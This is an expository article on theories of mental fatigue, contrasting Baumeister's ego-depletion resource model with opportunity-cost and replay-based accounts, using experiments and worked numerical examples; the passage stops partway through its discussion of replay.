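# Resource-depletion and opportunity-cost theories of mental fatigue

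## Mental fatigue and the dispute over its cause

Mental fatigue is the change in feeling, choice or performance that sustained mental work brings on and rest relieves. Psychologists and physiologists have studied it for more than a century without agreeing on its cause.

Suppose a woman has spent five hours multiplying large numbers in her head. In the first hour she carried her digits correctly and hardly thought about stopping. Now she sometimes drops one, each problem feels harder than the last, and she badly wants to do something else. On the *resource account*, which the social psychologist Roy Baumeister made famous, her work has used up part of a limited resource, leaving less for the next problem. *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and Kable, 2013) sets out the *opportunity-cost account*, on which her wish to stop signals that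 her mind could now be doing something worth more than arithmetic, and no resource need have run down. On the *combined account*, the hours of exertion have physically increased the effort that concentrating takes, and she weighs that greater effort against whatever she gains by going on.

Practice does not eliminate mental fatigue. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of…* that after four or five hours of play, professional chess players typically start to make mistakes they would not make when rested.

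### Fatigue, effort, boredom and sleepiness

Five hours of multiplication will produce several states at once, and it takes some care to keep them apart.

Mental effort is the felt or measured exertion of sustaining demanding, non-automatic thinking. A fresh person can exert a lot of effort, but fatigue builds up as the work continues. Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, measured the two separately. In each of 120 short trials, participants either squeezed a handgrip to a set fraction of their full strength or rested. After every trial, one group rated how hard it had been, while two other groups rated how tired they felt. The task was physical, but the distinction also applies to thinking. Earlier experiments of this kind had also suggested that fatigue has two parts, one that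 fades during a short pause and one that keeps accumulating through short pauses, so relieving fatigue may require a much longer rest.

Effort also differs from difficulty. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau observe in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that making out a badly degraded picture can be difficult enough that people fail, without being effortful.

Boredom is the feeling that an activity is too dull to hold one's attention, and it can occur without exertion. Sleepiness is the urge to sleep, which depends heavily on the time of day and how long one has been awake. The American psychologist Raymond Dodge, whose presidential address appeared as *The Laws of Relative Fatigue* (1917), denied that sleep was the daily climax of fatigue. Some people work best in the evening, and restricting someone's activity brings on sleep more effectively than overworking them does: "Lecturers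 never go to sleep, the audience may."

People's ratings of their own fatigue do not distinguish these states very well. *Two paths to mental fatigue* (2025), a conference abstract whose analysis is still under way, reports that fatigue ratings rose about equally whether people had too little to do or too much. Those with too little to do were sleepier and more bored, while those with too much reported a heavier workload.

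A definition of fatigue can also presuppose one side of the dispute. Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn (2021), in *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue*, criticise a widely used definition on which fatigue is an awareness of reduced capacity due to an imbalance in the resources that activity needs. Because this definition includes a cause, it would make the opportunity-cost account false by definition. They object similarly to "lack of mental energy", which is either a metaphor or part of a theory. They propose separating fatigability, a fall in performance over time, from the sensation of fatigue, which is the feeling of needing rest or of putting in more effort than the results reflect. The definition at the start of this section is also neutral about the cause, and adds choice to the list.

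### Why arithmetic tires people and seeing does not

Cognitive control is the ability to override habits and impulses to follow a goal. Multiplying 47 by 86 in one's head takes a lot of it. The answer doesn't come by habit, so a person has to hold one partial product in mind while working out another, and ignore any wrong numbers that occur to them.

All the while she is also seeing. Her visual system picks out edges and colours from the moment she wakes, and she keeps her balance in her chair, and neither of these feels like work. Early visual processing and the control of posture run automatically, rapidly and unconsciously, and the limits that make arithmetic effortful do not seem to apply to them, as Otto and colleagues note. (A guard who watches a screen all night does tire, but what tires the guard is holding attention on a dull picture, which is cognitive control again.)

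People need no incentive to keep seeing, but they will give up money to avoid some mental tasks. A standard laboratory example is the N-back, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. This is easy when N is 1, but when N is 3 the participant has to keep a running list in mind and revise it at every letter. People rate the higher levels as more effortful and choose the lower ones when they can. In experiments that Otto and colleagues review, participants gave up money, and some accepted physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels.

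Any theory of mental fatigue has to explain why exerting control causes fatigue and seeing doesn't, and each account has its own difficulty doing so. If exertion drains a general supply, such as blood glucose, then vision should also drain that supply and suffer when it is low, because vision is brain activity too. Wiehler and colleagues raise this objection and add that, on the prevailing view, the brain's total energy consumption hardly changes with what a person is thinking about. A defender of the resource account therefore has to identify a resource that control uses and vision doesn't.

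The opportunity-cost account explains more neatly why multiplication is tiring and seeing is not. Many different tasks require control, so using it for multiplication makes it unavailable for the others, whereas the early visual system is used only for seeing. But this leaves open why the brain cannot exercise control over several tasks at once. On the combined account, any physical change that makes control harder to exert has to occur in the regions that exercise control and not in those that process vision.

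### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers measure mental fatigue by performance (whether people become slower or less accurate), by self-reported tiredness, and by effort-based choice, in which people choose between a small reward for little work and a larger reward for more. In *The Neurobiology of Cognitive Fatigue and Its Influence on Effort-Based Choice*, Steward and Chib offered participants these choices before and after bouts of tiring mental work. Once fatigued, participants were more likely to pass up the larger rewards that required more effort.

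Each measure has known faults. Performance can fall because people are bored, and practice, motivation or extra effort can keep it steady even when someone is worn out. Self-reports depend on how well people can observe themselves, what they think they ought to say, and how they each interpret the rating scale.

In a study by Wiehler and colleagues, 24 people did hard versions of two letter tasks for six and a quarter hours, while 16 people did easy versions. One was the N-back task, with N set to 3 for the hard group and 1 for the easy group. In the other, the colour of each letter determined whether participants had to judge it as vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case. The colour changed 12 times in every 24 letters for the hard group and once for the easy group. Between blocks, everyone chose between a small reward with little or no drawback and €50 with a larger one. The drawback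 was a delay, a demanding half-hour of mental work afterwards, a demanding half-hour on an exercise bike, or the risk of getting nothing. The researchers had set the small rewards so that each person would choose them about half the time at the start of the day.

Accuracy stayed above 80% in both groups and fell slightly over the day, by about the same amount in each. Reported fatigue rose in both groups, also with no detectable difference between them. The groups differed only in their choices. As the day went on, the hard-task group moved towards options that involved less delay, mental effort or physical effort, and the easy-task group did not. There was no such shift for risk, so it was not a general loss of interest in the €50.

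Wiehler and colleagues conclude that the choices measure the real fatigue of exercising control, and that self-report does not detect it. Alternatively, both groups may have been about equally fatigued, as they said, and the choices may have reflected some further effect of hard work that people don't ordinarily call fatigue. Forty participants are also rather few for showing that two groups' ratings do not differ. Either way, a study that uses only one of the three measures may lead to a different conclusion from a study that uses another, and much of the literature uses only one.

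Much of the evidence on performance comes from the two-task design. One group does a hard first task and another does an easy one, then both do the same second task. If the hard-task group does worse on the second task, an effect of the first has carried over. *Effort-based decision-making and cognitive fatigue* (Audiffren, Capa and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant in which the same people do both conditions on different days.

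Souron and colleagues (2026), in *Mental fatigue impairs cycling endurance performance and perception of effort*, used that variant with 18 people. On one day the participants spent an hour on a Stroop task, which shows the names of colours in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue. Sometimes they had to read the word and sometimes name the ink colour. On another day they watched a documentary for an hour. After each session they cycled at 80% of their peak power until they could not go on. They lasted 887 seconds on average after the Stroop task and 999 after the film. Cycling felt harder from the start after the Stroop task, although the electrical activity of ten leg muscles did not differ significantly.

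The weak point of the design is the easy task, because an hour of film and an hour of colour words may differ in how boring they are as well as in how much control they demand. Boredom could cause some of the impairment that researchers attribute to effort, or could hide it if the easy task is the more boring one. Audiffren and colleagues report a suggestion that this has contributed to the inconsistent results of replication attempts. Souron and colleagues had their participants rate boredom separately from fatigue, a precaution that any test of the rival accounts seems to need.

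### A century without a settled theory

Fatigue was a practical worry before it became a subject of theory. The Columbia physiologist Frederic Lee opened *The Nature of Fatigue* (1910) by joking that schoolmasters were already sadly familiar with the subject. Teachers College in New York published Tsuru Arai's 115-page study, *Mental fatigue*, in 1912.

Dodge thought that the practical importance of mental fatigue had harmed the science. According to a 1917 summary by the physician Havelock Ellis, Dodge doubted that the declines commonly treated as mental fatigue were ever simply the result of tired nerves. Nervous tissue had proved quite resistant to fatigue in the laboratory, and extreme mental fatigue tends to leave people over-excitable, which one would not expect if their nerves were exhausted. The experiments also differed from those on muscle, which stimulate the same tissue in the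 same way repeatedly. In mental work, performance declined most when the task was most complex, which Dodge attributed to competition between associations.

Dodge believed that real mental fatigue existed, and he proposed two laws for it. The first was that any decline in work is relative to the strength of the stimulus, so emotion or worry can keep a tired person going, perhaps to their harm. The second was that when several tendencies compete, the more fatigued one tends to give way to the fresher ones. His example was a person lying awake in bed, for whom a little fatigue on one side is enough to make the whole body turn over. On this view, long mental work ends more because other activities compete with it than because the worker has run out of anything. Dodge concluded that relative fatigue "is not exhaustion, but prevents it". His account includes both the competing activities of modern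 opportunity-cost theories and the tiring processes of resource-depletion theories, though he had no way to measure either.

The question stayed open. In 1945 Huxtable, White and McCartor repeated Arai's work with three subjects and published the results as *A re-performance and re-interpretation of the Arai experiment in mental fatigue*. In 2011 the psychologist Robert Hockey remarked that there was still no mature theory of mental fatigue. The abstract for a February 2026 CNRS seminar, *Origins and consequences of cognitive fatigue* (2025), contains the same admission.

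### Where the accounts part

The newer work adds the economic concept of opportunity cost to Dodge's competing tendencies. The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of the best alternative given up by continuing it. Suppose a man is spending Saturday afternoon on his tax return when he could be swimming or napping, and he would rather swim. The opportunity cost of the tax return is the value of the swim. The nap doesn't count, because he couldn't do both. If a friend then offers him a ticket to a match he would enjoy even more than the swim, the opportunity cost rises, although the tax return is no harder than before.

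The accounts differ on three questions. The first is whether earlier effort harms later performance. If a stock has run down, performance should suffer on any new task that draws on the same stock. If fatigue only reflects the value of doing something else, people should largely recover when they switch to a task that is worth doing. The second is whether hours of hard thinking physically change the brain. The resource account requires something to fall, and the combined account requires some change that makes control harder to exert, while the opportunity-cost account could be true without any such change. The third is whether fatigue depends on rewards and alternatives. This matters most to the opportunity-cost account, which implies that the telephone call about the match should make the tax return more tiring. Changing rewards alone is a less decisive test. Higher pay tends to improve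 the performance of exhausted people, which seems to count against the idea that the stock is empty, but people who were saving the last of it might also use it for a large enough reward.

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are an odd but useful test of what each theory requires. CNRS's seminar abstract begins by observing that a computer can play chess for as long as it stays plugged in, while a human brain tires within hours. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and produces each new token with one run of its network, called a forward pass. A forward pass takes about the same amount of computation whether the token belongs to a hard proof or a nursery rhyme, and it does not wear out the network. A defender of the resource account would have to find something in such a system that work uses up. The obvious candidate is the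 context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, which fills as the model works. A defender of the opportunity-cost account would have to find something better that the system could be doing instead.

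## The view that effort drains a limited resource

The resource account owes much of its fame to an experiment with radishes and chocolate. In *Ego Depletion*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (1998) had 67 students skip a meal and come to a room that smelled of freshly baked cookies. The table held the cookies, some chocolates and a bowl of radishes. The researchers told some students to eat two or three radishes and no chocolate, and others to eat the chocolate and no radishes, then left each of them alone with the food for about five minutes. A third group got no food. Everyone then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The figures were impossible to trace this way, and the researchers measured how long each student kept trying.

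Students who had eaten chocolate kept trying for 18.9 minutes on average, those given no food for 20.9, and those who had eaten radishes for 8.4.

The chocolate eaters lasted no longer than the students who got nothing, so the chocolate had apparently not made anyone more persistent. Resisting it seemed to have made the radish eaters less persistent. Resisting a cookie and tracing a figure have little in common except that both require people to override what they feel like doing, and the researchers concluded that both draw on one limited supply. But the radish eaters got the less appealing food and may have felt less like obliging the experimenters, and giving up early on an impossible puzzle isn't obviously a failure.

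Baumeister chose the name *ego depletion* in homage to Freud, who thought the self was made partly of energy. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource*, define it as the state of having less of the resource, so their definition already includes a cause. The cause is left open if the term refers only to the reported effect, that exerting self-control makes later self-control worse.

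### One stock for many kinds of self-control

Baumeister recalls in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that the idea came from reading older research, where people's self-control seemed to deteriorate with use. Navy personnel could not watch a sonar screen attentively for hours, even when a submarine they missed might sink their ship. People who tried to diet and give up smoking at the same time did badly at both.

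His theory, the strength model, makes three main claims: many different acts of self-control draw on one stock, each act lowers it, and rest restores it. A first act of self-control should therefore make a second one harder. If self-control were instead a mental program that has to start up, the first task should get it running and make the second easier. The model also differs from the idea that attention is limited. Someone trying to remember a telephone number has less attention for a conversation, but gets it all back after letting the number go. A stock takes time to refill, so the impairment should outlast the task that caused it.

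The experiments that followed mostly used the two-task design, with deliberately different tasks. People hid their feelings during a sad film, or broke a habit they had just learned, and then held an arm in ice water or worked on puzzles. Baumeister and Vohs also cite evidence that exerting self-control impairs logical reasoning and the ability to draw inferences from a text, but not rote memory or general knowledge. In one experiment on rest, people stood on one leg while counting down from 2,000 in sevens. After a ten-minute break, they did as well on a handgrip task as people who had stood on both legs and counted in fives.

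The strength model originally held that self-control drains the resource, rather than mental effort in general. Muraven, Shmueli and Burkley tested the model in *Conserving Self-Control Strength* (2006) by having some participants try not to think about a white bear for five minutes, which was supposed to use up self-control, while others did moderately difficult multiplication. Participants rated the two tasks as about equally effortful and frustrating, but the researchers regarded multiplication as fairly automatic because it involves little inhibition. By that reasoning, five hours of multiplying large numbers would drain the resource much less than five hours of resisting chocolate. The model therefore began as a theory of willpower and had to be extended to explain why hard thinking is tiring.

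The theory was extended in stages. One experiment in the 1998 paper already suggested that making a choice is depleting, and later studies reported that people who had made a series of decisions did worse at self-control afterwards. Customers ordering a car or a made-to-measure suit increasingly accepted the default option as the decisions went on. Depletion also seemed to reduce initiative. When a computer that was meant to run the next part of an experiment showed only static, depleted participants waited almost 50% longer before going for help. The finding closest to ordinary mental work, also reported by Baumeister and Vohs, is that people who thought carefully about logic problems later showed poorer self-control than people who answered them quickly.

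Baumeister and Vohs acknowledged in 2016 that there was no clear evidence that planning itself depletes people. Simple plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" even seem to protect people from depletion, presumably because they leave less to decide.

### From running out to saving

For a while, some psychologists thought the resource had a physical basis. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others proposed that it was closely tied to glucose, the sugar that blood carries to the body's organs. They reported that blood glucose fell after people exerted self-control, that low levels were associated with poor self-control, and that a sugary drink restored performance but an equally sweet diet drink did not.

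Baumeister and Vohs have since withdrawn the first of these findings, which their own laboratories could not reliably reproduce, and they describe the idea that the brain runs out of fuel as "no longer tenable". They still hold that glucose matters. But other researchers had found that people recovered immediately after rinsing their mouths with a glucose solution and spitting it out, which did not measurably raise their blood glucose.

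A simpler problem with the idea of running out was that the supply would have to be very small for a five-minute task to exhaust it. Depleted people also did well when experimenters offered them money or told them that their efforts would help others, so they must have had some of the resource left. Muraven and colleagues wrote that people in this state are often "not willing" to exert enough self-control, rather than unable to. According to this conservation version of the resource account, they are saving what remains in case they need it later.

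Baumeister and Vohs draw on research into physical exercise to explain why people would start conserving energy long before it runs low. Muscles feel tired well before they fail, and the physiologist Tim Noakes explained this by a "central governor", a mechanism in the brain that monitors exertion and produces fatigue as a precaution. Daniel Evans and two colleagues applied the idea to self-control in 2015. On their account, the governor cannot easily measure how much glucose the body has stored, because the stores are in many places, and can only detect that some is being burnt. Baumeister and Vohs compare this to counting the ashes of a fire instead of the remaining logs. The governor may be detecting adenosine, a by-product of glucose use whose build-up is associated with feeling tired. It would then react when people used glucose faster than they could sustain for long, even if they were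 in no danger of running short soon.

The evolutionary reason for this caution is more speculative. Baumeister and Vohs suggest that the immune system sometimes needs a lot of glucose, and that our ancestors, who had little body fat and ate irregularly, benefited from keeping some in reserve to fight infected wounds.

In *Self-control and limited willpower*, Baumeister, André and colleagues (2024) still emphasise conserving the resource rather than exhausting it. They say that the theory covers decisions, planning and initiative as well as self-control, and that it retains a link to glucose. They think that the rival explanations have largely failed and that the effect is well replicated, though critics dispute this. They recommend longer and harder first tasks to make sure that people are tired. One question they consider open is whether depletion can become chronic, as perhaps in burnout.

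### The stock in numbers

The theory's central idea fits on one line:

next level = present level − effort spent + recovery

"Effort spent" here means how much of the limited resource an activity uses. Research on suppressing thoughts of white bears suggests that this amount may not match how hard the activity feels.

Suppose someone starts the morning with 100 units of the resource, and her work lowers this by 2 units a minute after allowing for recovery. After 40 minutes she has 20 left. She can then do a task that needs 15, which would leave her with 5, but she will fail at one that needs 30, no matter how large the reward.

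In the simple version of the theory, people use the resource until it is gone. She would therefore do the task that needs 15 for any pay, and no amount of pay would enable her to do the task that needs 30. In the conservation version, she values what she has left, so she refuses the smaller task when the pay is low and does it when the pay is high.

The less of the resource a person has, the more each unit is worth to her. Suppose, for illustration, that a stock is worth ten times its square root and a task uses 15 units. If she starts the task fresh, with 100 units, the stock's worth falls from 100 to about 92, a loss of about 8. If she starts it after 40 minutes of work, with 20 units left, the worth falls from about 45 to about 22, a loss of more than 22. A reward worth 12 would therefore get her to do the task when she is fresh but not after the 40 minutes, while a reward worth 30 would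 be enough at either time. Any other curve that flattens out as the stock grows would give the same pattern.

Better performance for pay is therefore evidence against only the simple version. But even the conservation version implies that a tired person cannot complete some tasks, like the one that needs 30, however much they are paid.

Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, developed a formal model of this kind, in which the brain plans how to use a limited supply of energy over a longer period. They suggest that the reserve is glycogen, a form of glucose stored in astrocytes, the cells that support neurons. Their model accounts for both how people respond to rewards and how low blood sugar impairs thinking. The glycogen proposal makes the conservation version more definite, since researchers could in principle measure glycogen.

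### What saving predicts

On this view, taking the money also leaves a person less able to do later tasks. If she does the task that needs 15 units of the resource, she has 5 left, while someone who refused it still has 20. If an unexpected third task then needs 10, only the person who refused can do it right away. If rest restores 1 unit a minute, the person who took the money must rest for five minutes before she can attempt it.

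The conservation version therefore predicts that rewards postpone a deficit and make it deeper when it comes. Baumeister describes this pattern in depleted people who had a good incentive. They could still perform well, but were "extra depleted" afterwards. He adds that tired muscles behave the same way. In an experiment that Baumeister and Vohs cite, putting people in a position of power and leadership eliminated the depletion effect, but the same people then did very badly on a surprise further test.

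Expected demands should also affect how much effort people make now, mainly when their resource is already low. Someone with 100 units can use 15 now and still easily meet a demand for 10 later, but someone with 20 can't do both.

Muraven and colleagues tested this with 93 students, who spent five minutes either suppressing thoughts of a white bear or multiplying numbers. The experimenter told them they would next hold a hand in ice water for as long as they could bear it, then watch a very funny comedian. Half also learned that they must not laugh or smile, which would take a great deal of self-control. The experiment actually ended with the ice water.

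The students who had suppressed their thoughts and expected to have to keep a straight face took their hands out of the ice water soonest. The expectation made no difference overall and shortened the times only of those who had already exerted self-control, as the conservation version predicts. These students also said that saving their energy had been more important to them, but the researchers asked only after the ice water, when the answer might have been an excuse. The statistical evidence was not strong. The combined effect of past and expected demands was statistically significant, but the basic depletion effect just missed significance (p = .07).

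Studies disagree on whether holding back effort helps people on later tasks. Muraven and colleagues reported that people who held back on a second task did better on the third. Jeffrey Graham and two colleagues found in 2014 that people held back during exercise if they expected a further challenge, but then did no better at that challenge. They suggested that switching between mental and physical tasks might explain the lack of benefit. This explanation fits poorly with the strength model, which holds that both kinds of task draw on the same resource.

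### Waste and weakened circuits

The limited resource could be the brain's capacity to tolerate waste rather than a supply of fuel. In *The waste disposal problem of effortful control* (2016), the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd proposed that exerting control is a problem because it leaves waste in the brain. His candidate was amyloid beta, a protein fragment that active neurons release and that the brain clears largely during sleep. Waste builds up with effort, which reduces the remaining capacity, and rest restores it. If the brain can tolerate 100 units of waste and has accumulated 80, it has room for 20 more.

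If fatigue comes from a build-up of waste rather than a shortage of fuel, more fuel should not help, but anything that speeds up the removal of waste should. Holroyd's waste proposal also differs from the ash-counting account, although both involve by-products. Ashes are harmless, and the central governor uses them only as evidence that something has burnt, whereas in Holroyd's proposal the by-product is itself the reason for stopping.

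Holroyd (2024) later proposed in *The controllosphere* that the brain's structure makes some of its states less energy-efficient than others, and that mental effort is related to being in the inefficient states. This theory again explains effort in terms of energy, but the explanation depends on how efficiently the brain uses energy rather than on a limited supply running out.

André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019), in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control*, treat the limited resource as the condition of the brain circuits that exert control rather than as a fuel. They suggest that the salience network, which picks out what currently matters most, sends a slow rhythmic signal to the regions working on a task, at four to eight cycles a second. This signal keeps those regions focused on the relevant information. In their model, a limited number of small groups of neurons produce the signal.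 When these groups work hard for a long time, the connections among them weaken, and so does the signal. The brain can compensate by recruiting more groups, and the more it has to recruit, the greater the feeling of effort.

Suppose there are 100 such groups, and a task needs a signal of strength 50. If each group contributes 1 when rested, the task takes 50 groups. If each contributes only 0.7 after two hours, it takes about 71. Performance is as good as before, but the work feels harder. Once the contribution falls below 0.5, even all 100 groups are not enough, and performance drops. This would explain why people can stay accurate through a long day while finding the work more and more unpleasant, a pattern that is hard to explain if performance simply depends on how much of the resource is left.

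Glucose has a different role in this theory. Using a lot of it causes fatigue by producing adenosine, which makes the neurons less able to fire. The capacity to exert control still falls with use and recovers with rest, so the equation still applies. But André and colleagues also hold that people decide how much effort to make by weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, including the weakened circuits, which brings their theory close to the combined account.

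### A stock that nobody has measured

André and colleagues concede that resource models have not clearly defined what runs down, a serious admission given that Baumeister is a co-author. The lack of a definition exposes the conservation version to the objection that it seems to fit any result, since no one can measure how much of the resource is left. Its supporters can say that tired people who do badly were saving their strength, and that those who do well chose to spend some of what they had in reserve.

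The objection is more pressing given the things that overcome depletion, which according to Baumeister and Vohs include a funny video, a small gift, words connected with religion, and a picture of a man in a business suit with the caption "you can do it". None of these seems to refill a resource. Baumeister and Vohs agree, and say that such things probably just encourage people to keep using it.

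Four experiments by Joshua Clarkson and colleagues conflict even with the idea that people conserve the resource when they believe it is running low. The researchers gave people a depleting task, then told some that it would exhaust them and others that it would energise them. Those who expected to be exhausted did better afterwards than those who expected to be energised, the opposite of what the idea predicts. Baumeister and Vohs write "We remain confused", and tentatively suggest that two simultaneous signals of exhaustion may have prompted the body to release extra glucose, like a runner's second wind. The theory will be difficult to refute if this explanation can be used whenever results contradict it.

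Defenders of the resource view reply to the objection by arguing that nobody would be sparing with something unlimited, so if people allocate their self-control carefully, there must be a limited amount of it. This is true, but it doesn't show that the amount goes down with use. A single-lane bridge can take only so many cars at once, so somebody has to decide who crosses first, but the crossings don't make the bridge narrower. The opportunity-cost account treats the capacity for control as limited in this way.

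A better reply is that the equation rules out some results, even if no one knows the numbers. Encouragement and money can change how much of the stock people use, but they can't add to it. The conservation version would therefore have trouble explaining why people who had worked hard for a reward on a second task did just as well on an unexpected third one, without rest, as people who had held back, if that happened. For the test to be fair, its defenders would have to say in advance how much work nearly exhausts the stock.

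Resource theorists have begun to distinguish mild from severe depletion. After one short task, people who believe that willpower is unlimited show no depletion effect. In a study that Baumeister and Vohs describe, this advantage disappeared after four depleting tasks in a row, and on one measure the believers did worse than everyone else, as would be expected if they had not been conserving the resource. In 2016 Baumeister and Vohs knew of no result in which anything had overcome severe depletion. However, André and colleagues point out that muscles can tire until they stop working and that no one has shown this for mental fatigue, so the idea that the resource can run out completely is still an inference.

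People who hold this view find it most persuasive that fatigue seems to carry over between unrelated tasks. Baumeister and Vohs imagine a student, Mark, who has to choose between revising for a test and going drinking with his friends. The drinking he would miss by revising is worth the same whether or not he spent the afternoon holding his temper in an argument. If the argument still makes revising harder, something must have carried over from the afternoon to the evening, and a partly drained resource would explain it. The strength of this reasoning depends on whether the carry-over is real, which replications can test. If it is, anyone who rejects the idea of a limited resource needs another explanation for why the argument made revising harder.

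## The view that fatigue signals the value of doing something else

The opportunity-cost account also starts from a limit. Kurzban and colleagues argue that certain mental processes, especially those that exercise cognitive control, can serve only a few tasks at once. This differs from a limit on how much thinking a person can do in a day. While the woman multiplying 47 by 86 uses these processes to keep track of partial products, she can't also use them to plan her sister's birthday or rehearse a complaint to her landlord.

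The opportunity cost of multiplying is therefore the value of "the next-best use to which these systems might be put". On this account, her mind keeps estimating that value and weighs it against what she gains from the arithmetic. She feels the result as effort, which is unpleasant and moves her to take some of the processes off the arithmetic. Her performance falls because her thoughts drift to the birthday and she forgets to carry a digit, even though she is as able to carry digits as she was before.

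On this view, people can use only so much mental capacity at once, but using it does not deplete it. Someone who can hold one long multiplication in mind at nine in the morning can still hold one at two in the afternoon. If she has a good enough reason to concentrate, she should perform as well as before, unlike someone whose mental resources have run low.

### When switching pays

Suppose the arithmetic is worth 10 points a minute to her at the start, counting her pay and any interest she takes in it, and that this falls steadily by 1 every ten minutes. The best alternative, planning the birthday, is worth 6 a minute throughout. After t minutes the arithmetic is worth

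10 − t/10

points a minute, which equals 6 when t is 40. From then on she does better by switching.

If she has an hour in all, she earns 420 points by multiplying the whole time, and the same by switching after 20 minutes. She earns the most, 440 points, by switching after 40 minutes.

Each extra point a minute from the task delays the best time to switch by ten minutes, and each extra point from the alternative brings it forward by ten. If the task earns her 2 more points a minute, she should continue for 60 minutes. If her only alternative is staring at the wall, worth 3, she should continue for 70. If a friend offers her something worth 8, she should stop after 20. If the task and the alternative both rise by the same amount, the best time to switch stays the same.

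Suppose she switches at 40 minutes and ten minutes later learns that her sister has called off the party. The arithmetic is now worth 5 a minute, which is less than the party planning was but more than staring at the wall. She should go back to the arithmetic, and she should be as good at it as before.

The example assumes that the arithmetic loses value over time. Something has to change, or she would either never start or never stop. The first hour of sums may please the experimenter more than the fifth, and meanwhile messages pile up on her phone and she gets hungry. These reasons are plausible, but they vary from case to case, and none of them explains why hard work should bring on the change sooner than easy work.

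### Why people cannot control several tasks at once

The account must also explain why the limit exists. With a second set of control circuits, the woman could multiply and plan the party at the same time. Otto and colleagues argue that fully independent control systems would interfere with each other, much as two conflicting commands to the same arm would. People also do not seem to have one system that sets priorities for several others working in parallel, although this is possible in principle. They can combine tasks only after extreme practice, and even then mostly when the tasks involve different kinds of stimuli and responses.

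The psychologist Sebastian Musslick and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen base their explanation on how the brain represents tasks. Different tasks share representations, which speeds up learning. A child who has learned to add prices can soon add distances, because both use the same representation of number. The drawback is crosstalk. If she is adding prices while someone reads out a telephone number, some of its digits may end up in her total. Otto and colleagues note that even a small overlap can cause catastrophic interference, so it is safer to do such tasks one at a time. One of the main purposes of control may be to ensure this.

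On this explanation, people can do only one demanding thing at a time because their brains share representations across tasks, which speeds up learning, and not because they are short of neurons or fuel. A brain with separate representations for every task could do more at once but would have to learn each task from scratch. Otto and colleagues suggest that broad, shared representations are most useful while a task is new, and that after practice, finely separated ones make it easier to switch between familiar tasks, although these seem to engage more neurons.

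Several findings that Otto and colleagues review fit this explanation. If control keeps overlapping processes apart, people should be more reluctant to do tasks with more overlap. People do prefer to avoid switching between rules that apply to the same stimuli. When researchers measured what wages people demanded for slightly different versions of the N-back, resisting distracting letters was one of the parts of the task for which people wanted more pay. People also prefer updating their memory often to holding the same contents for a long time, as one would expect if their reluctance grows for as long as a task occupies shared representations.

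These findings are better evidence for a bottleneck than for the idea that people estimate the value of an alternative. Keeping similar letters apart might be unpleasant even for someone with nothing else to do.

### Fatigue as the value of replay

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues argue in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (2021) that a complete theory must specify the alternatives to the current task and explain why their value changes over time. They propose that the brain does useful work at rest, and that fatigue signals how valuable that work would be now.

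The work they mainly have in mind is *replay*. As a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire at particular places. When the rat stands still or sleeps, the cells often fire again in sequence, tracing a route through the maze much faster than the rat could run it. The rat has never taken some of these routes. Researchers have recently found signs of something similar in resting people. Replay seldom occurs while a rat is running, probably because the hippocampus can represent only one location at a time. The rat therefore has to stop to replay, and any food it could have reached in the meantime is an opportunity cost.

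Replay helps because people and animals can often learn more from what they already know. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess has all the information needed to find the best move, but still has to work out what follows from the rules. Similarly, a rat that has found food at the end of a corridor can work out, without running the maze again, that it should turn left at the junction three corridors earlier.

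Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw had already worked out a formula for the value of replaying a single step:

value of replay = gain × need

The gain is the extra reward the animal can expect per visit to a place because replay has improved its choice there. The need is the number of future visits it can expect to make, with later visits counting for less. Agrawal and colleagues added the cost of the delay:

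net value = d × (gain × need) − (1 − d) × V

Here V is the total future reward the animal can expect if it acts at once, and d is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after a delay the length of one replay. When the net value is positive, the animal does better to stop and replay. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people experience this situation as fatigue.

Suppose V is 100 and rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that replaying a step takes about 0.04 times as long as running it, since replay in rats covers about 1,000 centimetres a second and the rats run at about 40. That makes d about 0.996, so waiting for one replay loses the rat roughly 0.42. If replaying a confusing junction would gain the rat 0.5 per visit, and it can expect 3 more visits, the replay is worth about 1.5 and the rat should stop. Once it knows the junction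 well, another replay might gain it only 0.1 per visit, or about 0.3 in total, so it should keep running.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated an agent searching for a reward in a grid of squares. On its first attempt it did not replay, because it had not yet found the reward and had nothing useful to work out. After it found the reward, it replayed a great deal while it was still choosing its route badly. Once its choices were good enough, it acted without replaying. It replayed much less in an easier grid, where it learned the route sooner.

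Replay was heavy while the agent still had to deliberate, and Agrawal and colleagues identify this period with fatigue. Their model therefore offers an explanation for why hard tasks are more tiring than easy ones. The 1-back soon becomes automatic and needs little deliberation, while the 3-back continues to need control.

The model also gives a reason why rest should help. The psychologists William Helton and Paul Russell interrupted people who were doing a monotonous task of watching for signals. Those who rested did best afterwards, those who carried on with the task did worst, and those who switched to a different task did better the less it had in common with the original. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a similar task would have occupied the representations that replay needs. The result counts against the view that all demanding work draws on one general resource. But the groups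 would also have finished in this order if the work had tired only the circuits that did it.

### What replay changes, and what it leaves unexplained

Kurzban and colleagues allow the forgone alternative to be anything that would use the same mental processes, including another demanding task, whereas Agrawal and colleagues argue that fatigue depends on one alternative, offline thinking that will improve later decisions. The telephone call about the match may make the man keener to leave his tax return, but it gives him nothing new to replay, so it should make him more tired on Kurzban's account but not on Agrawal's.

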